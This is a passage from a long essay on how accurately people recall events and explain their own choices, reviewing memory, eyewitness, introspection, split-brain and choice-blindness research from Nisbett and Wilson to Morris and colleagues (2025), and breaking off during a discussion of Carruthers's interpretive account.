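Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, tested recall of events that the researchers could check. One was a mask-fitting procedure that a hospital required of its employees, and another was an audio-guided art tour that the researchers had designed. Two days to two years later, people described what had happened in as much detail as they could. The researchers split each account into details and checked every verifiable one against what had happened. Between 93% and 95% of these details were correct.

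In TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?*, Diamond adds that 76% of the participants made at least one error. This is consistent with the finding that about 94% of what they said was right. If someone reports 23 checkable details and each has an independent 6% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.94^{23}$, or about 76%.

People had also forgotten most of the experience. In Scientific American's *Our Memory Is Even Better Than Experts Thought*, the memory researcher Nicole Rust puts the amount recalled after two days at 15% or 22%. Suppose a tour contains 100 details and a visitor mentions 20, of which 19 are correct. She has correctly recalled only 19% of the tour, but her account is 95% accurate, and only its accuracy measures her reliability. In the study, the amount people recalled fell with age and delay, but its accuracy did not.

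The share recalled also depends on how finely researchers divide up an experience. In *Decoding episodic autobiographical memory in naturalistic virtual reality* (2024), people freely recalled about 16 of 30 events, both immediately and a month later, though the earlier tests may have helped them remember.

Diamond and colleagues also described their methods to memory scientists and other academics and asked them to predict the results. On average, the respondents expected more than half of the recalled details to be wrong. Rust suspects the experts were pessimistic because their field had concentrated on how memory works rather than how well it works, and studying how it works draws attention to its failures. If so, the selection effect described earlier misled them.

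But the 93–95% figure also has limits. Diamond points out that nobody misled the participants or asked them leading questions, and they had no similar events to confuse with the tour. They could also leave out anything they were unsure of. The figure covers details rather than their order. Baycrest, the Toronto institute where the research took place, reports that older adults in a related study were less likely to remember the true sequence of events.

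People do much worse when someone else chooses what they have to remember. *Minimal memory for details in real life events* (Misra, Marconi and colleagues, 2018) tested people's memory of walks they had recorded with head-mounted cameras. The next day, participants watched one-second clips and said whether each came from their own walk or from another person's walk along the same route. They were right 55.7% of the time on an outdoor route and 63.2% in a museum, compared with 50% for guessing. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it for only about 11% of the outdoor clips. The test required a yes or no for every clip, so people who had forgotten had to guess, and their wrong guesses counted as errors.

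*The Fallacy of an Airtight Alibi* (Laliberte, Yim and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 51 adults carried phones that logged their location for a month. After a further week, the researchers asked them where they had been at particular times and gave them four places to choose from. The participants chose the wrong place 36% of the time. Guessing would have been wrong 75% of the time, but an error rate of 36% would still be alarming in a police interview. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants tended to confuse places that they had visited at similar times or that were close together.

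### When a witness is confident

Wixted, Mickes and Fisher report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018) that mistaken identifications played a part in 70% of 350 convictions that DNA evidence later overturned in the United States. Most psychologists concluded that eyewitness memory is unreliable. Wixted and colleagues argue that it is reliable if the memory is uncontaminated and investigators test it properly and consider how confident the witness is on the first test.

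Wixted and colleagues use "reliable" in a special sense, in which a witness who is often wrong can still be reliable if she is unsure when she is likely to be wrong. They think her initial confidence can serve the same purpose as the odds of a chance match in a DNA result. A DNA test on a degraded sample may produce a match that one person in four would also produce by chance, but people don't call DNA testing unreliable for that reason, because the result includes those odds. A long delay might leave a witness with fewer confident memories without making the confident ones any less accurate.

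To support this, they cite a review of 15 mock-crime experiments in which confident identifications of the suspect were nearly always correct and unconfident ones much less so. A study of real robberies in Houston gave a similar pattern, although the researchers had to estimate accuracy because they could not be certain who was guilty. Wixted and colleagues also report how often people were right when describing what they had seen:

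| What people described | Condition | Details or answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Assaults captured on security cameras | Ordinary police interviews | 96% |
| Armed robbers in Oslo | Ordinary police interviews | 87% of checkable attributes |
| The killer of the Swedish minister Anna Lindh | Witnesses had discussed the murder before their interviews | 58% |
| A supermarket robbery, three months later | High confidence / low confidence | 85% / 61% |
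| A filmed crime | Plain statement / statement with "I think" or "maybe" | 90% / 65% |
| A filmed crime | Free to say "I don't know" / required to answer | 91% / 79% |

The Lindh case is a single event, so the low figure might have other causes, though the researchers who studied it thought contamination was the most likely explanation. The experiment with "I don't know" answers is easier to interpret because the experimenters decided who had to answer. Forcing people to give answers they would rather have withheld raised the error rate from 9% to 21%.

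Wixted and colleagues also re-examine the wrongful convictions. In 161 of the DNA cases, a witness who had identified the wrong person testified confidently at trial. Information about the witness's first identification survives in 57% of these cases, and in all of them the witness was unsure at that stage. Testing memory can make a face more familiar, so a witness who chose tentatively at a line-up can become certain by the time of the trial. Since all these cases ended in error, they cannot show how often confident witnesses are right. They are evidence against the idea that mistaken witnesses are usually confident from the start, although no information about the first identification survives for the other 43%.

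Other psychologists accept much of this but worry about how courts will use it. Wade, Nash and Lindsay agree with the main argument in *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, but warn that psychologists could now overstate the reliability of eyewitnesses after having understated it for years. Berkowitz and Frenda, in *Rethinking the Confident Eyewitness*, question how confidence is collected and assessed outside the laboratory, and how often real cases meet the conditions that Wixted and colleagues require. In a commentary described in Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, Greenspan and Loftus found that American police commonly follow some of the recommended procedures but not others.

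There is also a statistical difficulty. The accuracy of an identification depends on how often the police suspect is guilty, as well as on the witness. Suppose that half of all line-ups contain the culprit and that 95% of confident identifications of the suspect are correct. The odds in favour of guilt are then 19 to 1. If only one line-up in five contained the culprit, but witnesses behaved in the same way in each kind of line-up, the odds would be

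$$\frac{1}{4}\times 19=\frac{19}{4},$$

so about 83% of confident identifications would be correct. Nobody's memory would be any worse, but a juror who relied on the 95% figure would trust these witnesses too much.

### Why no single rate will do

Treating the free-recall figure of 94% as the accuracy of memory in general would lead someone to put too much trust in an alibi for an unremarkable afternoon, while applying the false-recall rate from the word lists would lead them to doubt a visitor's account of an art tour for no good reason. An average of the two figures would be of little use in either case.

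The effect of delay also varies. Free recall of the staged events remained accurate for up to two years even as people forgot more of them, but Rust reports that the accuracy of memories of verifiable events from the attacks of September 11, 2001 fell from 88% after a week to 77% within a year. Confidence is a good guide to accuracy in a well-run first line-up but a poor one on a word list, where people can be sure they studied a word that was not on it. Researchers therefore have to measure both accuracy and how well confidence predicts it under each set of conditions.

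The most important difference for self-explanations may be between volunteering a memory and answering someone else's question. The visitor on the art tour could talk about whatever she remembered well, but a director who has to say why she hired Tim cannot choose an easier question. She may also feel that "I don't know" is unacceptable.

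## Identical stockings: what people say caused their choices

The best-known evidence against self-explanation comes from shoppers who were asked much the same question as the director. Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when interviewers asked them why, nobody mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that knit, sheerness and weave seemed better reasons for liking stockings. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

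Nisbett and Wilson made the discovery by accident while trying unsuccessfully to sway shoppers by changing how the garments smelled. In a similar survey, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and again chose the right-most one too often. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why, but they thought people might carry over a habit of shopping around and so hold off on choosing the first items they see.

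### What the shoppers got wrong

The pairs were identical, so a real difference in knit can't explain why anyone preferred one. But a shopper might have found the last pair sheerer because she handled it last. If so, she was right that she chose it because it seemed sheerer, but didn't know why it seemed that way. Similarly, the director would be right that she hired Tim for his experience, even though she was wrong to believe he had it. The experiment cannot distinguish this possibility from one in which the shopper made up her reason after choosing.

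Her denial that position mattered is harder to defend, although it may be true in some cases. Even if position had no effect, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-most pair, and nobody can tell which of the shoppers who picked it would have done so anyway.

Nisbett and Wilson roughly measured this problem in another experiment, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words, some designed to bring a particular answer to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target answer rose from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

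Since 10% would have given the target answer without the cue, about half of the cued students who gave it would have done so anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" could be a complete and accurate explanation. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by estimating how many students each cue had influenced and comparing that with the number who, when asked directly, said it had influenced them. For some target words nobody reported an influence, while for one, the number who reported it was 244% of the number who had probably been influenced. Even a perfect match between the two numbers would not show awareness, because the students who reported an influence might not be the ones the cue had affected.

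People also named causes that had no effect. Another 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

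In a further experiment, participants reversed cause and effect. They watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent behaved either warmly or coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most people who saw him behave coldly found them irritating. These viewers insisted that these features had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged the features.

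### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people's reports of what influenced them are often wrong, and that even correct reports come from shared theories about causes, not from access to the mental process. The stocking and word-pair experiments support only the first conclusion. A false explanation might come from a bad theory, a faulty memory or embarrassment, and it cannot show where true explanations come from.

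Nisbett and Wilson relied on observers for that. In their experiments and in earlier ones by Bibb Latané and John Darley, researchers described the situation to people who had not taken part and asked them to predict what would influence behaviour. Latané and Darley had shown that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants denied that the other bystanders had affected them, and observers predicted that they would make no difference. Students who read *Rabbit, Run* without the description of the crib predicted that it would have much the same effect as the other readers claimed to have felt.

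Nisbett and Wilson describe the most thorough test, an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Participants read a long application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and said she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether participants expected to meet her. Participants then rated her on four qualities and said how much each factor had affected each rating. Observers, who had only a one-line summary of each factor, predicted how it would affect such ratings.

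| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were very accurate on the intelligence judgement, where common sense is clear about what ought to count, and observers were just as accurate, at 0.98. Both groups did badly on the other three judgements. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

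The agreement on intelligence is only weak evidence that participants were guessing from common sense. If common sense is right about what affects judgements of intelligence, someone who remembers her own reasoning will give the same answer as someone who guesses. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, just as the same odd error in two exam scripts suggests a common source more strongly than the same correct answer does. Participants and observers made similar mistakes about what affected liking, so it is reasonable to think participants were also guessing from common sense.

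The experiment does not establish that people's accuracy about such judgements is close to nil, because each correlation rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. If we treat the factors as a sample of possible influences, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.85 to 0.91 for the correlation of 0.14.

The comparison also used group averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose good credentials raised one reader's rating by one point and another's by three, and each reader reported this correctly. Two observers both guess two points. The average effect, report and guess are all two points, so the observers seem as accurate as the readers, even though each reader was exactly right about herself and each observer was a point off for both readers. Nisbett and Bellows could not have detected this, because each reader saw only one version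 of the file, and nobody could say how she would have rated the applicant without the credentials.

The claim about shared theories could be true even if self-explanations were highly reliable, as they were for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that people "will often be right" about the causes of their judgements and behaviour. For example, someone who is hit by a stranger will dislike the stranger and know why. They expected accurate reports when the real cause is plausible and easy to call to mind, and when few other plausible causes are present. They also expected university admissions officers and car mechanics to explain their decisions fairly accurately, because both have learned explicit rules for making them.

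Their paper therefore supports the claim that whatever introspective access people have is too limited to make their reports reliable without a good theory, but not the broader claim that most everyday self-explanations are false.

### An argument from chosen failures

Nisbett and Wilson said they chose the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. But they added that this attempt to bias the results had failed. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many things they expected to be irrelevant mattered. They were no better at predicting the effects than participants were at reporting them.

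They offered this as reassurance, and it does show that they had not hand-picked each error, but it does not make the experiments a fair sample of self-explanations. If the two psychologists who designed the experiments couldn't predict which influences would work, common sense was a poor guide to those questions. An experiment on why people dislike strangers who hit them would have given a different result, but the answer is too obvious for anyone to have run it.

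Only one of the experiments produced what Nisbett and Wilson called reasonably good accuracy. Students watched a documentary while the projector was out of focus or a power saw was running in the hall. Neither distraction affected their ratings of the film. Most of the students who saw the blurred picture correctly said it had not affected their ratings, though 27% thought it had lowered at least one. Among those who heard the saw, 55% wrongly said the noise had lowered at least one rating.

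A high error rate on questions chosen this way doesn't determine the overall error rate, as the earlier formula showed, so the stocking study alone cannot show that people generally don't know why they act.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for evidence of accuracy in other people's research. The best they found came from studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores, or stockbrokers assessed shares, and then said how heavily they had relied on each piece of information. Researchers compared these statements with the weights that best predicted the experts' judgements. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who reviewed these studies, stressed how much the two differed, but nearly all the studies found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson attributed it to training. A stockbroker might be repeating the rules she had learned. To rule this out, they wrote, researchers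 should check whether what she says about her own weights predicts her judgements better than what she believes about a colleague's weights.

### Objections to the design

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. Under that position, an inaccurate report counts as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, while an accurate one counts only as the lucky use of a theory.

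The comparison with observers was meant to allow for evidence of access to mental processes, since a participant who did better than observers would seem to have such access. However, Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people can do better than observers by knowing how they have reacted to similar things in the past, what they were attending to or what they intended. They counted this as access to mental "content" and not to the process. Given that exception, it is hard to think of a result that would have shown access to a process. Smith and Miller complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report.

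Smith and Miller also argued that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's data gives clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Bellows's study offers the best support for the claim about shared theories, but its analysis is also the most disputed. Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they have it.

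A later critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called the 1977 review selective and incomplete, and argued that its data could be explained by "demand characteristics", cues from which participants can guess what an experimenter wants or expects. For example, a student who has just heard an apology for the noise of a power saw may infer that the noise was a problem. The critique also called the comparison with observers confounded, since participants and observers might agree either because both lack access to the participants' cognitive processes or because the same cues suggest the same answer to both.

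Nisbett and Wilson had anticipated some of this. They conceded that participants' sense of what was expected of them might have affected the experiments in which the supposed cause had no effect, and that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accepted that participants may often have been right to say that something else mattered more. But these concessions don't fully explain the stockings result. Embarrassment might explain why people denied the effect of position when asked about it. It less naturally explains why nobody mentioned position when simply asked for a reason, because the shoppers would have had to know the reason and keep it to themselves.

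### Reporting a thought and inferring a cause

Ericsson and Simon gave the most developed reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). Their model of how people produce verbal reports distinguishes information a person attended to from information she did not. Attended information passes through short-term memory, and she can report it accurately at the time or very soon afterwards. Later she has to retrieve it from long-term memory, which is less dependable. If she never attended to the information, she has nothing to retrieve, so she has to infer an answer when asked.

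One of Ericsson and Simon's examples is a boy who had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he correctly said he did not know. They refused to accept this answer and pressed him until he gave a description, which did not fit the actual signals. Ericsson and Simon blame the error on his lack of any relevant memory.

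Ericsson and Simon argued that participants could not have answered many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review from memory. In one experiment, participants took a dummy pill before receiving a series of electric shocks. Some had been told the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, and they tolerated four times as much current as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. An interviewer then told them they had taken more shock than average and asked why. One typical answer was that the participant had built radios as a boy and perhaps got used to shocks. Ericsson and Simon point out that a participant cannot remember why he behaved differently from people in another group, because he never compared himself with them.

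A question about what someone would have done in other circumstances raises the same problem. The timing and precision of a question also matter. In some studies of learning, experimenters rewarded people for using certain kinds of words and concluded that people had learned to use those words more often without noticing the rewards. Ericsson and Simon observe that the experimenters tended to ask vague questions, such as what the experiment was about, sometimes after further trials without rewards. When experimenters asked promptly and specifically, people who had learned the pattern could generally report it. This is a weakness in tests of awareness, since a vague or late question can make people seem ignorant of something they knew a minute earlier. But as Nisbett and Wilson fairly point out, a very specific question can suggest the connection to someone who had never noticed it.

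In the studies that Ericsson and Simon collected, people's reports of thoughts they had attended to are generally accurate. In a sorting task analysed by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell, people stated a rule before placing each card, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. Because they stated the rule before acting on it, it is harder to dismiss as an afterthought than a reason given after a choice.

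Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret a famous case in Nisbett and Wilson's review. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most then thought of making a pendulum within about 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. According to Ericsson and Simon, those who didn't mention it said the solution came in a single step, while everyone who described several steps reported the hint. They take this to mean that some people recognised the solution too quickly to have intermediate thoughts to remember. However, Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the real one, and Nisbett and Wilson report that all of them credited the useless hint, which gaps in memory alone would not explain.

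Ericsson and Simon successfully defend reports of what people were thinking. Their defense works less well for self-explanation, because people who ask "why" in everyday life want to know the cause, whether or not the person explaining attended to it. The director may accurately remember thinking about Tim's experience as she decided, but she has to infer whether that thought caused her choice. On their model, her explanation will tend to be right when the cause was a consideration she had in mind, but she will be guessing when it was a factor such as an unsuspected bias or the order of the interviews.

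### Choosing homes and films

To find out how well people explain ordinary choices, researchers need to test explanations that involve ordinary causes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this for choices between options that differ in several ways, such as which home to rent. They report that earlier studies of such choices had mixed results and that critics had faulted the methods of much of this research. The critics they cite include Smith and Miller, and Ben Newell and David Shanks, who published a critical review in 2014 of claims about unconscious influences on decisions.

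In their main task, each participant made 100 choices between two imaginary homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, including its size, kitchen quality and the amount of traffic nearby, and these varied from one choice to the next. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. They were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to describe this later. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute. In another version, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices at the end.

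The researchers estimated what had really moved each person from her choices alone. In the fullest version of their model, a person gives each attribute a weight $w_i$ and multiplies it by the home's score on that attribute, $a_i$ for home A or $b_i$ for home B. The total is the value of the home to her, and the larger the difference between the two totals, the more likely she is to choose the better one:

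$$V_A=\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i a_i,\qquad P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(V_A-V_B)}} .$$

$V_B$ is the same sum for home B, and $\beta$ measures how consistently she follows the values. Suppose only two attributes matter to her, with a weight of 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.715. Home B scores 0.5 and 0.9, so its value is 0.555. If $\beta$ is 10, she will choose home A about 83% of the time. The researchers worked backwards from the known scores and choices, using a computer to search for the weights that best accounted for the choices.

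People often simplify such decisions, so the model also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might go by a single attribute, count every attribute she cares about equally, or notice only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Combining these in the ways that make sense gives six methods, including the full calculation. The full calculation, which earlier studies had assumed everyone used, best described only 40% of participants. When Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choices with known weights, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the correct shortcuts in more than 80% of cases.

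This known-answer test is slightly weaker than a ruler, because the experimenters set the attributes but could only estimate how much weight each participant gave them. Researchers who train a language model can choose how much weight it gives each attribute. The experimenters' estimates are still independent of what participants said about themselves. The director made only one decision, so it is hard to tell from her behaviour which attribute mattered. Across 100 choices, the large home sometimes has the bad kitchen and sometimes the good one, so each participant's behaviour shows how much each attribute mattered to her.

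### How accurate people were

The correlation between people's reported weights and their estimated ones averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A correlation measures how closely the two sets of weights rise and fall together, not the share of correct answers, so someone who overstated all her weights in the same proportion would still score 1. But the reported weights were also close to the estimates in absolute terms, differing by an average of 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films on a scale from −1 to 1.

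About half of those choosing homes had an easy task, because they relied on a single attribute and only had to say which one. Without the people who relied on a single attribute, the average correlations were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Knowing which attributes they had ignored doesn't fully explain people's accuracy either. When Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most weighted attributes, the averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, but only 0.42 for films.

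People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Of those choosing homes, 35% and 36% correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had and had not used, as did 47% of those choosing films, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. So most people were at least partly wrong about their method, though they often gave a good account of what they cared about. This difference in accuracy about the same choices is another reason not to assign a single reliability to self-explanation.

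People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the many other measures the researchers collected, including questionnaires on how much insight people think they have into themselves, predicted who would be accurate. Some of the variation may be noise, because each person's score rests on only nine attributes. If the rest is real, asking people how well they know themselves won't identify who explains their own choices accurately.

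Most specialists had not expected people to do so well. Morris and colleagues described the task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. Their average prediction for the correlation in the studies of homes was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. But the experts predicted almost exactly how many people would identify their shortcuts, so they did not underestimate people on every measure. Memory researchers had similarly underestimated the accuracy of free recall. Decision scientists may have become pessimistic for the same reason, since the most famous experiments in their field are also about errors.

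### Did they know more than an observer could?

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with observers, in a way that avoids the problem with averages. They matched each observer with one of the original participants, showed the observer all of that person's choices, and paid a bonus for accurately describing how the person had made them. These observers therefore had much better evidence than those in 1977, who had only a summary. They also had more incentive to be accurate than the original participants, who received no bonus for accuracy.

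The people who had made the choices still described them better. Observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was lower than the choosers' by 0.17 and 0.25. The choosers were also somewhat better than observers at identifying their own shortcuts. By the standard Nisbett and Wilson proposed, this is evidence of awareness, and it fits the definition of privileged access.

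It is less clear that the advantage came from introspection. Someone who knows she has always hated small flats could infer from that that size mattered to her, and her observer would not know this about her. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were describing. These checks are indirect, and the researchers accept that they do not rule out inference from private knowledge.

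Nisbett and Wilson could also reply that a person who decides to choose by location has formed a plan, and they always allowed that people know their plans. That reply would preserve their claim that people have no access to mental processes, but the claim would matter much less. If someone knows that she planned to choose by location, and she did so, then her explanation is correct, and the plan helped to produce her choice. Her explanation is based on what happened, even if a psychologist prefers to call the plan mental content rather than a process.

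### Are these choices more typical than the stockings?

People seldom have to say which of several identical objects is best. More often they choose between homes, jobs or applicants that differ in ways they care about, and they explain the choice by mentioning those differences. Such an explanation can be right, because the difference it mentions may be real and may have affected the choice.

In other respects the stocking survey was closer to everyday life, because it took place in a shop and asked people about one choice they had just made. Hardly anyone chooses between 100 pairs of homes from a table of nine attributes, and people can see from the table which features might be reasons. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to notice when nobody lists them, and that repeated, low-stakes choices may have encouraged simple strategies that are easy to report. Telling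 participants to watch how they chose probably also made their reports more accurate. About a fifth of the people recruited for these studies were not included in the analysis, some because they had given incoherent answers about which way an attribute affected them. That is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some people with poor self-knowledge.

Like the choice between homes, the director's decision involved real considerations that she had in mind, but a bias against Arya that no table would list may also have influenced it. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be motivated not to recognise social biases in their own choices, or may be unwilling to admit them. Their results make it more likely that she knows how much she generally cares about experience, but they are much weaker evidence that experience, rather than something she never considered,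 decided this choice in Tim's favour.

The two sets of results are compatible, since Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts accurate reports about plausible causes. Someone could report correctly that she chose a home for its size and be unaware that she also tends to prefer whichever home appears on the right. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the two homes and excluded anyone who chose the same side on more than 80% of the trials. A weaker preference for one side would only have added noise to their estimates, and they did not ask participants about it. A future study could estimate that preference for each person and ask about it alongside the nine attributes, so that the same people would have to explain both a plausible influence and an implausible one.

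## Split-brain patients and swapped photographs: does one process produce true and false explanations?

The stocking survey showed that position had influenced some shoppers, but not which ones. In two other kinds of experiment, researchers can tell that a particular person's explanation is false because they know something about her choice that she doesn't. These false explanations sound much like ordinary ones, so some philosophers and psychologists infer that the same process produces both.

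### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two hemispheres of the brain. Afterwards, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, and one flashed to the right reaches only the left. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

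In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient they called P.S. They flashed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures in a set he could see in full. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

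The shovel went with the snow, but the hemisphere that controlled P.S.'s speech had received no information about the snow. He could see his left hand pointing to the shovel and knew he had seen a claw, and his explanation connected the two. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that tries to make sense of things, "even for the wrong reasons", in the words of NEJM Clinician. Gazzaniga thought healthy people have the same interpreter and rely on it to explain their own behaviour.

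P.S. did point to the chicken because of the claw, so his answer contained a true self-explanation and a false one, about the shovel. If the interpreter produced both, it was right about the chicken because the relevant information had reached his left hemisphere, and wrong about the shovel because it had not. In that case, a process that gives false explanations can also give true ones when its evidence is good. But his answer doesn't show that one process produced both. His left hemisphere received the picture of the claw and controlled the hand that chose the chicken, so he may have remembered why he chose the chicken and guessed only about the shovel.

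It is also hard to generalise from P.S. to people who have not had the operation. Surgery had cut the usual route that would have carried information about the snow to the hemisphere that controls speech, and the experimenters designed the test to exploit this.

### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a conjuring trick to produce a similar error in healthy people. An experimenter showed each participant fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces, and she pointed to the face in each pair that she found more attractive. He then lowered both photographs and slid one across the table to her, and on some trials she had to explain her choice while holding it. On three of the fifteen trials, he had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used it to give her the face she had rejected.

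Two of the 120 participants saw through a badly performed trick, and the others experienced 354 swaps in total. They noticed 46 (13%) at the time. Including every swap that people claimed in a later interview to have noticed raised the total to no more than 26%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers also described the trick to those who had shown no sign of noticing it and asked whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would.

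Some of the explanations must have been false. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair, which only the other woman had. A few explanations must have referred to the original choice, such as one that mentioned a smile when the woman in the photograph he was now holding looked solemn. Many others would have suited either face. If someone says she liked the eyes, she may be describing the photograph in her hand or correctly reporting what attracted her to the first face.

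Researchers therefore know which face a person chose, but can only partly test the person's explanation for choosing it. They can show that some explanations are false, such as when someone who chose a blonde woman's photograph claims to have chosen it for her dark hair. When the photographs aren't swapped, the researchers cannot show that an explanation is true, because they don't know what made the chosen face more attractive to that person.

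### Comparing real and swapped choices

Johansson and colleagues expected people to show less feeling, detail and certainty when explaining a choice they had not made. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found no difference in any of these. The explanations were also about equally long, and people laughed about as often. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of cases. The researchers mention a radical interpretation of these results, in which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting is "something that needs to be argued for".

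For a follow-up study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, collected explanations from 80 more people. They left out the swaps that people had noticed, which gave them 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones to compare on more than thirty measures. In half of the sessions the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. These longer explanations produced the only significant differences:

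| Share of words in the longer explanations | Real choice | Swapped photograph | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think" | 3.6% | 3.9% | No |
| First-person pronouns | 4.7% | 5.3% | No |
| Nouns | 8.9% | 7.8% | Yes |
| Positive adjectives | 4.7% | 3.7% | Yes |

The differences in nouns and positive adjectives are probably not a useful sign of confabulation. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005. The researchers made about fifty comparisons, and at the 5% level chance would produce two or three significant results. Their methods could detect some differences, since they found more than twenty between the explanations that men and women gave.

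A listener therefore cannot expect to identify this kind of false explanation from its wording. This conclusion is weaker than the radical reading in two respects. First, the researchers were not comparing false explanations with true ones, since some explanations given after a swap may have been true, and nobody knows how many of those given without a swap were true. Second, different processes can produce explanations that sound alike. Lying, unlike honest speech, requires inventing something while keeping the truth in mind, yet Johansson and colleagues point out that untrained people distinguish lies from honest statements at about chance level, and that carefully tuned software is right only 60 to 65% of the time.

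### Carruthers's argument for a single process

Peter Carruthers has given the most developed argument for a single process. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, he holds that people know their own beliefs, desires and decisions through the same faculty they use to work out what other people think. This faculty interprets evidence, such as what someone says and does. When people interpret themselves, they can also draw on their own mental images and inner speech, but they still have to interpret these.

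In steps, the part of his argument that relies on confabulation is roughly this:

1. People who confabulate about their own thoughts seem to themselves to be introspecting.
2. In this respect their false reports are no different from anyone's ordinary reports.
3. The false reports come from interpretation, since the thoughts they describe did not occur and so nobody could have introspected them.
4. The impression of introspecting is therefore no evidence that ordinary reports come from anything other than interpretation.
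5. There is no other good evidence for a separate introspective process, so interpretation probably produces both kinds of report.

The argument is about thoughts in general, but it extends to self-explanations. If people can know even their current beliefs only by interpreting themselves, they presumably have to do the same to find the causes of their behaviour.

Carruthers supports the argument with experiments in which people seem to misreport their current opinions. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. The experimenters lead some to think they freely chose to write it and others to think they had little choice. Both groups argue equally well, but only those who think they chose freely report weaker opposition afterwards, or even support. If the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, these students play down its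 importance and then report the same opposition as before.

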